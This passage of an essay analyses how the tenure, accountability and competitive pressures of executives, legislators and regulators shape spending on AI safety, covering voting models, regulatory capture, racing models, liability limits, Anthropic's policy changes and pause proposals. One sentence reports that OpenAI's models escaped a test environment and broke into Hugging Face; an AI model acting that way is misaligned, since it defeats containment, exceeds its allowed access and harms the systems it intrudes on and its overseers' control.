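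Test results make a regulator easier to judge, but tests cover only the dangers their designers had in mind. In an earlier draft of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2005) analyze a case in which society must fix an official's mandate before anyone knows which of two tasks the public will care about more. The official puts all the effort into the task named in the mandate, even if the public turns out to prefer the other one, while a politician follows the public's new priorities. If a law required a regulator to test AI models only for whether they help with biological weapons, the regulator would have little reason to look for models that could disable a power grid.

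Alesina and Tabellini suggest letting politicians set the goal while officials choose the means. For AI, a legislature could decide which harms matter and how much risk to accept, and revise that decision every few years. A regulator would design the tests and rule on individual models. Maskin and Tirole's finding that unelected officials should have less discretion than elected ones also supports this division. The measurement problem would remain, since the legislature would need outside experts to check whether the tests measured the danger.

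### Officials whom a president can dismiss

Many appointees serve too briefly, and are too easy to dismiss, to behave like the officials in these models. Their median stay was about two years in older GAO figures. An appointee who can be dismissed for halting a popular AI model has reason to pander to the president, who may face an election.

Defenders of insulation reply that this is a reason to give officials fixed terms and protect them from dismissal, and that elections would only add another source of pressure. Alesina and Tabellini note that officials often receive terms longer than the electoral cycle for this reason. They also argue that even officials who serve briefly may worry about the long run, because later blame for short-sighted decisions can damage their professional reputations. Reputation has this effect only if peers eventually discover the mistake and value caution. An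 official who hopes to work for an AI developer may care more about a reputation for quick approvals.

Longer terms also risk leaving the public stuck with a bad official. If 80% of officials share the public's interests, one official making two decisions has a 20% chance of getting both wrong. With a different official for each decision, that chance falls to 4%, and Maskin and Tirole find that voters who dislike risk would prefer this if turnover itself did no harm. But the chance of at least one mistake rises from 20% to 36%, so the longer term is safer if a single wrong release could be catastrophic.

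A fixed term protects an official only while the law that sets it stays in force. Legislators could shorten the term or abolish the post if the official halted an AI model and the halt became unpopular. Kydland and Prescott's proposed two-year delay before new rules take effect would make this less tempting, since the change would probably come too late to help the halted model.

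## The view that elected legislators are more willing to impose safety costs

Voters would suffer most of the damage from a serious AI accident, while a company's shareholders would pay for only part of it. People who trust elected legislators more than executives or appointees therefore argue that legislators, who answer to the likely victims, have more reason to protect them than someone who answers to shareholders or to a president.

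In the earlier example, cutting the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point was worth $500 million to everyone together but only $20 million to shareholders. A board acting for its shareholders will therefore refuse to spend $100 million on tests that achieve this. If at least a fifth of the damage would fall on a legislature's voters, a legislature acting for them will require the tests, even if those voters own every share in the company. A legislator from a district where the company is a large employer may still object, because that district would bear a larger share of the cost than of the harm.

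### Imposing a cost and bearing one

A chief executive who owns 1% of the company and voluntarily agrees to the tests loses about $800,000, which is 1% of the $100 million minus 1% of the $20 million saved. A legislator who votes to require the same tests loses none of this money, but may lose some support and donations. If the executive refuses and the legislator votes yes, the legislator isn't necessarily more patient or public-spirited, because being willing to impose a cost on others doesn't imply being willing to bear it.

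The comparison would be fairer if the legislator had to pay for the tests out of the public budget. The $100 million would then compete with schools, roads and tax cuts, and voters would notice what they had given up. A legislator who readily votes for a testing law might well vote against that spending. Executives can also be more willing to impose costs than to bear them. For example, a chief executive who won't delay a launch alone may support a law that delays every company's launch.

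Who pays for safety tests may not matter to the people an accident would hurt, as long as someone runs the tests. But legislators who bear little of the cost of a safety rule also have little reason to reject a wasteful one. If the tests cost $100 million and prevent only $50 million in expected losses, because they cut the chance of an accident by just a tenth of a percentage point, a legislator may still vote for them because the law looks responsible. If the argument for legislators is right, they will demand more safety spending than executives choose, but not necessarily the right amount.

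### How the hope of re-election works

Legislators don't automatically do what voters want. In *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, Ferejohn (1986) assumes that voters ignore campaign promises, because nothing forces a winner to keep them, and judge office-holders only by results. Political scientists call this retrospective voting. Voters can't tell from the results how hard an office-holder worked, because results also depend on luck. They can only decide how good the results must be for the office-holder to keep the seat.

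The office-holder, who knows how favorable conditions are, makes the effort needed to win if

**c(T / g) ≤ D × (V − U)**

where

- T is the result that voters demand;
- g is how favorable conditions are, so that T / g is the effort needed;
- c is the personal cost of that effort;
- D is the discount factor, as in the earlier rule;
- V and U are what the office-holder can expect from the future after winning and after losing.

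Suppose that keeping the seat is worth 8 units of effort to an office-holder, and that the result voters get is effort multiplied by g, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If voters demand a result of 4, the office-holder delivers it half the time, so voters get 2 on average. If they demand 6, the office-holder gives up three times out of four, and voters get only 1.5 on average. Demanding 2 also gets them 1.5, because the office-holder delivers three times out of four but the result is small. If keeping the seat becomes worth 10 units, voters can demand 5 and get 2.5 on average. Voters therefore have the most control over people who badly want to stay in office, and critics of elections blame that same desire for short-term thinking.

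Voters' control over legislators depends on results that voters experience. A legislator who opposed testing will have to defend that vote if they face an election after an accident. An accident that might come fifteen years later will worry them as much only if they expect to still be seeking votes then. Long careers in Congress make that more likely.

Voters also need to judge by a common standard to control an office-holder. In another version of Ferejohn's model, the office-holder divides benefits among voters, and each voter looks only at their own share. If three voters each demand 10 and the office-holder needs two votes, the voter left out offers support for 9, another then offers it for 8, and the bidding continues until the office-holder needs to give them nothing. If voters judge by the total benefits to all voters instead, they regain full control. An AI catastrophe that would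 hurt every district gives voters something closer to a common standard than a bridge or a tax break does. But a legislator can still win over individual districts with data centers and government contracts while neglecting the shared danger.

### The last term

The hope of re-election has no effect on someone who cannot or will not run again. Ferejohn credits this point to a 1973 model by the economist Robert Barro, in which everyone knows when a politician's career will end. If the law allows three terms, voters cannot use the prospect of re-election to influence the politician in the third. Foreseeing this, they refuse to grant a third term, which makes the second term the last in practice. By the same reasoning, they then lose their influence in the second term and the first.

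Voters do elect people to final terms, as when a US president wins a second term. One likely reason is that politicians differ, whereas Barro and Ferejohn treat them as alike. *A Retrospective Voting Model With Heterogeneous Politicians* (Reed 1994) shows that when politicians differ, voters usually have to trade off getting the best performance from an office-holder against keeping only the best people in office. Voters may sensibly re-elect a legislator who seems to care about safety for its own sake, even to a final term, when the prospect of re-election will no longer influence that person.

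A last term can also make a legislator more willing to impose a safety cost. A retiring legislator can support a testing law that voters dislike without worrying about reelection. If voters want the law, however, retiring removes the electoral reward for supporting it. Members of Congress have no term limits, so most can keep the option of running again until they choose to retire.

A US president in a second term cannot run again, so appointees whom that president can dismiss answer to someone voters can no longer vote out.

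### Why a party may look further ahead than its members

A party usually outlives its members' careers, and its next candidates will suffer if voters blame it for a disaster. Alesina and Spear (1988), in *An overlapping generations model of electoral competition*, treat a party as overlapping generations of politicians. A politician who is about to leave has no election to lose, but younger colleagues who will soon run under the same party name have a reason to reward that politician for protecting the party's reputation.

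Barro suggested that parties could reward good conduct in a last term with a later appointment. Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed a pension that an office-holder would lose for misconduct, which resembles holding back an executive's pay. A party could use either to persuade a retiring senator to support AI testing, but only if its leaders expect voters to remember the party's position when an accident happens years later. The leaders may also be close to retirement, and a senator who wants no further post has little to gain from pleasing them.

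Two-party competition weakens this argument. A party that loses power can expect to return when its rival loses support, so it loses less by being defeated. In Ferejohn's terms, U rises and V − U shrinks. If the right-hand side of the condition falls from 8 to 5, the best that voters can get falls from 2 to 1.25. Ferejohn assumes that the parties don't differ in ability or aims and have no reputations to protect. An American party may care about an accident ten years away but not fear it much, because it expects to recover from one defeat.

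### Officials who depend on the industry they regulate

Defenders of legislators also doubt that officials become independent when voters cannot remove them. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) defines regulatory capture as the process by which industries or other interest groups gain undue influence over the agencies or lawmakers meant to regulate them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture need not involve corruption. An honest official who hears mostly from companies may come to see a problem as they do.

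*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three are true of AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), based on interviews with practitioners, describes the US government's teams of AI experts as typically small and overextended. Most of the country's AI security specialists work elsewhere, and the frontier developers employ hundreds of researchers. An agency may therefore have to ask a company whether a safety test is adequate, even though the company has a financial interest in the answer because it would pay for the test.

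Officials may also hope to work for the companies later. Suppose an official earns $200,000 a year and could earn $600,000 at an AI developer. If halting a popular model cuts the chance of getting that job from 30% to 10%, the halt costs the official $80,000 a year in expected pay. A rule against dismissal would not reduce this loss. Officials could also benefit from strict rules, since companies might pay well for someone who knows those rules from the inside.

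Many people have moved from government to the AI industry. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes corporate influence, had counted 98 former senior Biden administration officials at AI-industry companies by August 2026 (*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, 2026). The group includes consulting firms and venture capital investors as well as AI developers, and it gives no total for all senior officials who left. It also acknowledges that the Trump administration may have pushed out some who had planned to stay. The count does not show that any official went easy on a company to get a job in the industry.

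Individual cases are just as hard to interpret. Dean Ball advised the White House on AI in 2025, moved to a think tank, and announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI (Page, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*, 2026). Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in the first Trump White House, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026 (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*, 2026). That was five years after the administration ended, which makes it less likely that the seat was a reward for what he did in office.

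People also move from industry into government. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These recruits may share their former employers' assumptions, but they also know where a developer is likely to cut corners. A ban on hiring from industry would protect the agency from those assumptions but deprive it of that knowledge.

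Industry experience does not guarantee that an official will keep a post, either. In April 2026, the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns had finished onboarding (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The department gave no detailed reason.

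### One vote for many issues

The hope of re-election may do little for AI safety if voters choose their legislators for other reasons. *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley and Coate, 2003) examines this problem by comparing elected regulators with those appointed by politicians. A voter has one vote for a candidate who will decide on taxes, schools, crime and much else. Few voters choose a candidate because of regulation, but people with a large stake in the regulated industry may. A politician can therefore gain by siding with the industry, even when most voters disagree.

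Suppose 70% of voters favor a law on AI testing, but none of them would change their vote over it. The other 30% oppose the law, and a sixth of them (5% of all voters) would change their vote over it. A party that backs the law risks losing that 5% and gains nobody, so both parties oppose it despite its majority support. If voters elected an AI regulator separately, the 70% would win.

States that elect their electricity regulators offer some evidence for the theory. Besley (2002), in a summary also titled *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, reports that households in these states paid about $60 a year less for electricity, at 1992 prices, than those in states that appoint them. But the states with elected regulators had more power interruptions between 1984 and 1997, which suggests that companies there invested less in their networks. The regulators seem to have imposed costs on companies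 to keep bills low, possibly making the power supply less reliable later. An elected AI regulator might likewise favor cheap, popular products over slow testing.

Those who trust legislators reply that bundling matters less as an issue becomes more prominent. In the example, supporting the law becomes the winning position once more than about 7% of its supporters would change their vote over it, since 7% of 70% is roughly 5%. If the industry's campaign spending wins over another 3% of voters, the threshold rises to about 11%. A serious accident could push that share of supporters past either threshold within weeks, although a law passed then would come too late to prevent the accident.

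Prominent issues can help extreme candidates. *Direct Democracy and Political Extremism* (2025) models this effect for voters who hold extreme views on such an issue and give it great weight. If AI became a prominent issue of this kind, the candidates who gained might be those who promised to ban advanced models or abolish all AI rules, rather than those who favored careful testing.

Some US states let citizens put a law directly on the ballot, so people can vote on it separately from candidates. Besley and Coate (2008), in *Issue unbundling via citizens initiatives*, find that this can bring policy on that issue closer to what voters want, though with important caveats. Letting citizens propose laws may also reduce the advantage of extreme candidates. *Direct Democracy and Political Extremism* finds that such candidates received significantly less support in state legislative elections where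 citizens had this right.

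## The view that competition matters more than anyone's time horizon

A legislature that requires safety tests binds every developer, whereas a chief executive who orders them binds only one company. People who stress competition think this difference matters more than how long anyone stays in office. In their view, even a leader who expects to run a company for thirty years, and cares as much about harm in the thirtieth year as about harm today, won't be the only one to pay for safety, because rivals would carry on as before and most of the benefit would go to others.

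### A race between two patient companies

Suppose two companies are each about to release a model in a market worth $100 billion. If they release at the same time, each earns $50 billion. If only one stops for three months of testing, it earns $20 billion and its rival earns $80 billion. An attacker will use whichever untested model is available, so the chance of a disaster is 20% if either company skips the tests and zero if both run them. A disaster would cost each company $100 billion, and both leaders are patient enough to count that loss in full.

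The table shows what each company can expect on average, in billions of dollars.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | Company 50, rival 50 | Company 0, rival 60 |
| **Company skips the tests** | Company 60, rival 0 | Company 30, rival 30 |

The company does better by skipping the tests whether its rival runs them (60 against 50) or skips them (30 against 0). The same is true for the rival, so both skip the tests and get 30 each, although they would have had 50 each if both had tested. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the leading AI developers' position in the same way.

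When the rival skips the tests, testing alone doesn't reduce the chance of disaster, so A in the earlier rule is zero and patience makes no difference.

### More rivals and less safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), modelled a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will cause no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability after subtracting its safety level. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

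**safety level = m / (n × e)**

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Here

- n is the number of teams;
- e is enmity, which runs from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster;
- m is how widely capability varies between teams, compared with the speed a team gains by dropping all safety.

If m and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. When hostility is lower, with e at 0.5, two teams take no risk, but five still accept a 60% chance of disaster.

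Teams also take more risk when they know how their capabilities compare, because a team with a narrow lead could lose it by putting much effort into safety. With two fully hostile teams, the average safety level falls from 0.5 to about 0.33 once both teams' capabilities are public.

Nobody in this model leaves office or discounts the future, so short horizons can't cause the danger it describes. But the model assumes one race with a single winner. Real developers release AI systems every few months and share the market, so a company that falls behind can often catch up and loses less from a delay than the model implies.

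### Safety work that benefits other companies

Frontier developers sell other businesses access to their models, and those businesses also gain when a developer makes its model safer. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one such developer and several competing customers, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost.

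The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over the fee. Suppose $2 million of training would save ten agencies $300,000 each, or $3 million in total. If bargaining gives the provider only half of that, it receives $1.5 million and won't do the training. This example leaves out competition between the agencies, but it shows why Tsoy finds that a provider may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry.

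The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Competition can therefore increase safety spending when the company that pays also gets the benefit.

The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, where much more of the benefit of safety would go to people who are not customers. In the model, a legal minimum standard raises safety investment, though a very strict one could cut profits enough to drive the provider out of the market.

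### Losses beyond a company's assets

Courts could make developers pay for the harm they cause to others, which would give owners a reason to prevent it. But a company can't pay out more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this weakens the incentive to take care. If an accident could do more damage than a company's assets can cover, the company treats the loss as equal to its assets.

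Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and a set of tests would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The tests are worth $100 billion to everyone combined. The owners can lose at most $1 trillion, so the tests are worth only $10 billion to them, and they will reject tests that cost $20 billion. If the disaster would do $50 trillion in damage, the tests would be worth $500 billion to everyone combined but still only $10 billion to the owners.

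If the share price already reflects the risk, owners who plan to keep their shares for forty years would make the same calculation as owners who plan to sell next year. Patience affects how much weight owners give to their own losses, but it doesn't make them liable for other people's losses.

Smaller developers have even less to lose. For the owners of a company worth $10 billion, the same tests are worth only $100 million, so a small company may skip tests that a large one would run and put pressure on the large one to follow. Some shareholders could lose more than their stake in the developer. A pension fund that owns shares in hundreds of companies would lose money on many of them in a $10 trillion disaster. Such a fund might want more testing because of what else it owns rather than how long it plans to hold the developer's shares.

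### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for withdrawing a safety promise. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, the company was not to train or release models with dangerous capabilities until it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause but kept the existing safeguards. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

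Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons when it announced the change: tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had become dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards, and American politics had turned against regulation.

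Cost affected what Anthropic would do alone. In May 2025 it had introduced safeguards that make its models harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons, and it found the expense reasonable. But protecting a model from theft by the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies, according to a report by the research organisation RAND that Anthropic cites.

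Under its new policy, Anthropic still commits to delays in some circumstances, once it has a model that could greatly speed up AI research. If it has clear evidence of a significant lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. On the competition argument, these are the cases in which a company would accept a delay, since a clear leader loses little by delaying and a delay achieves more when rivals are careful too.

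In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was weaker than many people thought. The policy had, since its second version, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. They doubt that the company would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

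### Calls for a way to slow down together

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called for the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development worldwide. The company expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way outsiders could verify. It said it could pause alone immediately, but that this would mainly change who was in front. An agreed pause would need rules about what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Compliance would be hard to check because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. A company that secretly continued could take the lead.

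The proposal let Anthropic express concern without giving up any revenue until its rivals gave up theirs. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the proposal came days after the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing.

In a broader appeal on 28 July 2026, called "Pacing the Frontier", employees of several developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

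On the first day, 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The total later reached 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Signing did not commit anyone to a delay, so the numbers are better evidence that people were worried than that they would accept one.

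The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported several objections to the request. Christian Catalini, an economist, asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said the companies could simply stop. Other critics suspected large developers of wanting rules that would keep out newcomers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected instead that the request's wording played down the chance of AI wiping out humanity.

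Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took a different view of the danger in an article published the same day. He argued for putting superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities) in everyone's hands instead of restricting it to a few institutions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). In August, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay signed by Zuckerberg, added that even a two-month lead was extremely valuable and that delaying American releases by a month could let foreign models race ahead. But it accepted that taking longer to deal with new risks could make sense when American companies led by more than a few months.

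Zuckerberg founded Meta and still controls it, so fear of losing his job is unlikely to explain this opposition to delay. Competition explains part of it, but he also thinks concentrating AI in a few hands is more dangerous than spreading it. Someone who believes that would oppose many restrictions even without a foreign rival.

### Whether competition is an excuse

A leader who doesn't want to pay for safety can always blame competitors, since nobody can observe what the company would have done without them. If rivals were the only obstacle, the company should welcome rules that bind every company. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Amodei asked Congress on 30 November 2026 to consider mandatory audits and government power to block the training or release of dangerous models.

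But Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of asking for one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Support for regulation may also be self-interested. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, arguing that large developers could afford the fixed costs more easily than start-ups.

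Competition is also a poor excuse for leaving out safety measures that need few resources. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or money for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. Neither would have taken much money or time, or let a rival get far ahead.

The strongest version of the argument, that no company ever accepts a delay alone, no longer fits the evidence. In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment, and that six weeks was a lot in a race where American developers were rarely more than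 a few months apart. OpenAI had also paused some training after the break-in at Hugging Face, but it was responding to an accident that had already happened.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. It also notes that Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month and warned them that safety measures could reduce revenue. False statements to investors carry legal risks, so the company probably did postpone something. But the delay may have set Anthropic back less than it seems. Smaller research projects continued, which would recover some of the lost time, and better security protects both the public and Anthropic's property.

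Competition for staff and customers can even push developers towards more safety. Amodei says that when recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies became more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that this can work but doubts that Anthropic's practices are good enough to be the model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first policy.

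### What patience can still change

Patience matters more for spending that doesn't slow a company down. Suppose one company in the two-company race could spend $1 billion on safety research and publish the results, cutting the chance of disaster from 20% to 18% even if both companies skip the tests. The company would reduce its own expected loss by $2 billion. A leader who gives future harm less than half its full weight would not fund the research. One who counts future harm in full would fund it alone if necessary, but would still prefer the other company to pay.

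A patient leader also has more reason to support regulation. A law that made both companies test would raise each one's expected result from $30 billion to $50 billion. Suppose complying costs each company $5 billion. A leader who gives future harm more than a quarter of its full weight would gain from the law, and one who gives it less would lose. So two leaders who both skip the tests today may take opposite sides on a proposal to require them.

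Patience can also affect a leader's willingness to coordinate. Suppose each leader would count a disaster as a $200 billion loss, because they also care about people outside the company. A leader who gives future harm half its weight counts only $100 billion, as in the table, and skips the tests whatever the rival does. If the rival tests, a fully patient leader prefers to test too, because testing is worth $50 billion and skipping is worth $40 billion. If the rival skips, testing is still $30 billion worse than skipping. The patient leader will therefore test only if they are more than 75% sure that the rival will, which makes outside verification valuable.

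But a long horizon can also make winning more attractive. Suppose a company that breaks an agreement to test gains a head start worth $10 billion a year, but the expected harm is $40 billion and would come soon enough for any leader to count it in full. A leader who looks three years ahead sees a gain of $30 billion and keeps the agreement. One who looks ten years ahead sees a gain of $100 billion and breaks it. The temptation is greater for a leader who thinks the first company with self-improving AI could dominate all the others, a possibility that Zuckerberg's August essay describes.

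*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) urged developers to negotiate a pacing agreement themselves, with independent checks, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. But even patient leaders who trusted each other might need the government's permission to carry out such an agreement. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a joint slowdown could count as collusion between competitors, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal.

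## Whether the harm would come while today's leaders are still in office

Competition limits what a patient leader can achieve alone. Where a leader's choice does make a difference, how much they would pay for safety depends partly on whether they expect to be in office when the harm comes. Most of today's chief executives, directors and legislators will still be in office if serious harm from AI is two years away, but few will be if it is twenty years away. People therefore disagree about how much tenure matters partly because they disagree about when the harm will come.

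### What a leader who may leave would pay

In the decision rule, p is the chance that a leader is still in office when the harm comes, and r is the share of the loss the leader would still feel after leaving. The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a safety measure would spare a leader an average loss of $1 million if the harm were immediate, and the leader counts later harm as much as immediate harm. A 15% chance of leaving each year is close to the rate for chief executives of large companies. A 40% chance fits a political appointee who expects to stay two or three years.

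| Years until the harm | Yearly chance of leaving | Chance of still being in post | Largest cost accepted if r = 0 | Largest cost accepted if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 72% | $723,000 | $861,000 |
| 10 | 15% | 20% | $197,000 | $598,000 |
| 20 | 15% | 4% | $39,000 | $519,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 36% | $360,000 | $680,000 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.6% | $6,000 | $503,000 |
| 20 | 40% | 0.004% | $37 | $500,000 |

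For distant harm, what leaders still stand to lose after leaving office matters more than how long they stay. If they lose nothing from harm that comes after they leave, the appointee would pay half as much as the chief executive to prevent harm in two years, and about a thirtieth as much to prevent harm in ten. If they would still bear half the loss after leaving, the appointee would pay only about 16% less than the chief executive to prevent harm in ten years.

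Uncertainty about when the harm would come makes leaders more willing to pay for safety. Suppose the chief executive thinks the harm is equally likely to come in two years or in twenty. The chance of still being in post is 72% after two years and 4% after twenty, so the chance of being in post when the harm comes is the average, 38%. If the chief executive were sure that the harm would come in eleven years, halfway between the two dates, the chance would be only 17%.

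In practice, departures also cluster around known dates. President Trump's second term ends in January 2029, and most of the appointees still in office will probably leave then. For them, moving the harm from 2028 to 2030 lowers the chance that it comes while they are in office by much more than a two-year delay usually would. A senator elected to a six-year term in November 2026 can expect to be in office in both years.

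### A catastrophe that would kill the decision-maker too

Leaving office is no escape from a catastrophe that kills everyone. In that case r is 1, and the rule shrinks to

**s × A × L × D > k**

Tenure no longer affects the decision. The chief executive and the appointee would each accept a cost of up to $1 million, however far away the harm was. Age could still matter, since a 75-year-old leader may not expect to be alive in twenty years, but that is equally true of a leader who holds office for life.

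Leaders might still refuse to pay. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, tests that would cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point are worth $10,000 to a chief executive who counts only their own life. If the tests cost the company $100 million, a chief executive who owns 1% of it would bear $1 million of that, and would have to value their own life at $1 billion to agree. The same tests are worth $3.4 trillion to 340 million Americans together.

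### What a society would pay to protect its own members

The calculation looks different when everyone shares the cost. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, worked out how much a society should spend if its members value only their own lives. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from these assumptions:

- Without any spending, AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and the danger comes all at once in ten years.
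- Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The average American's remaining life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. A rough version of the formula shows where such a large number comes from:

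**share of GDP ≈ W − 1 / (x × T)**

Here W is what people would pay to remove the removable risk, measured in years of GDP; x is the fraction of that risk that one year's GDP would remove; and T is the number of years until the danger comes. In ten years, a person who is now 40 will have perhaps thirty years left, worth about 120 years of today's consumption. Removing half a percentage point of risk is worth 0.5% of that, so W is 0.6. With x at 0.5 and T at 10, subtracting 1 / (xT), or 0.2, leaves 0.4, which is 40% of GDP. The exact answer is lower because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before and people miss consumption more as they give up more of it.

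The formula also implies that a society should spend nothing when W × x × T is less than 1. This product is 3 in the baseline, but it would be 0.3 if the risk of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%.

The table shows how the best yearly spending changes when Jones alters one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction: 0.5% or 2% | 8.3% of GDP | 23.2% of GDP |
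| Part of the risk that spending can remove: 20% or 80% | 5.9% | 20.8% |
| Part of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes: 20% or 80% | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| Value of a life: $5 million or $15 million | 8.3% | 20.2% |
| Time until the danger: 5 or 20 years | 16.9% | 10.2% |

If people also cared about a future population as large as today's, the best level of spending would rise to 29.5% of GDP. Jones then ran 10 million simulations that varied the assumptions together. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

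The date of the danger matters much less to the society in Jones's model than to an officeholder who may leave before it arrives. When the danger moves from five years away to twenty, the society spends two-fifths less each year but for four times as long, so its total spending rises from about 85% of one year's GDP to about 204%. Over the same change, an officeholder with a 15% chance of leaving each year and nothing at stake afterwards would be willing to pay 91% less.

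The assumptions about what money can achieve are the weakest, because nobody knows how much spending a year's GDP would reduce extinction risk. Jones puts less weight on the exact figure than on its rough size. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said the right amount was far above current spending and suggested at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

Other economists reach similar conclusions using different methods. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year for complete safety, even at AI experts' lowest risk estimates. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to future generations.

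### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Leaders of AI companies have recently given dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that fall within many current terms of office. In October 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said he expected AGI in two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that as recently as December 2025 he thought it could be five to ten years away.

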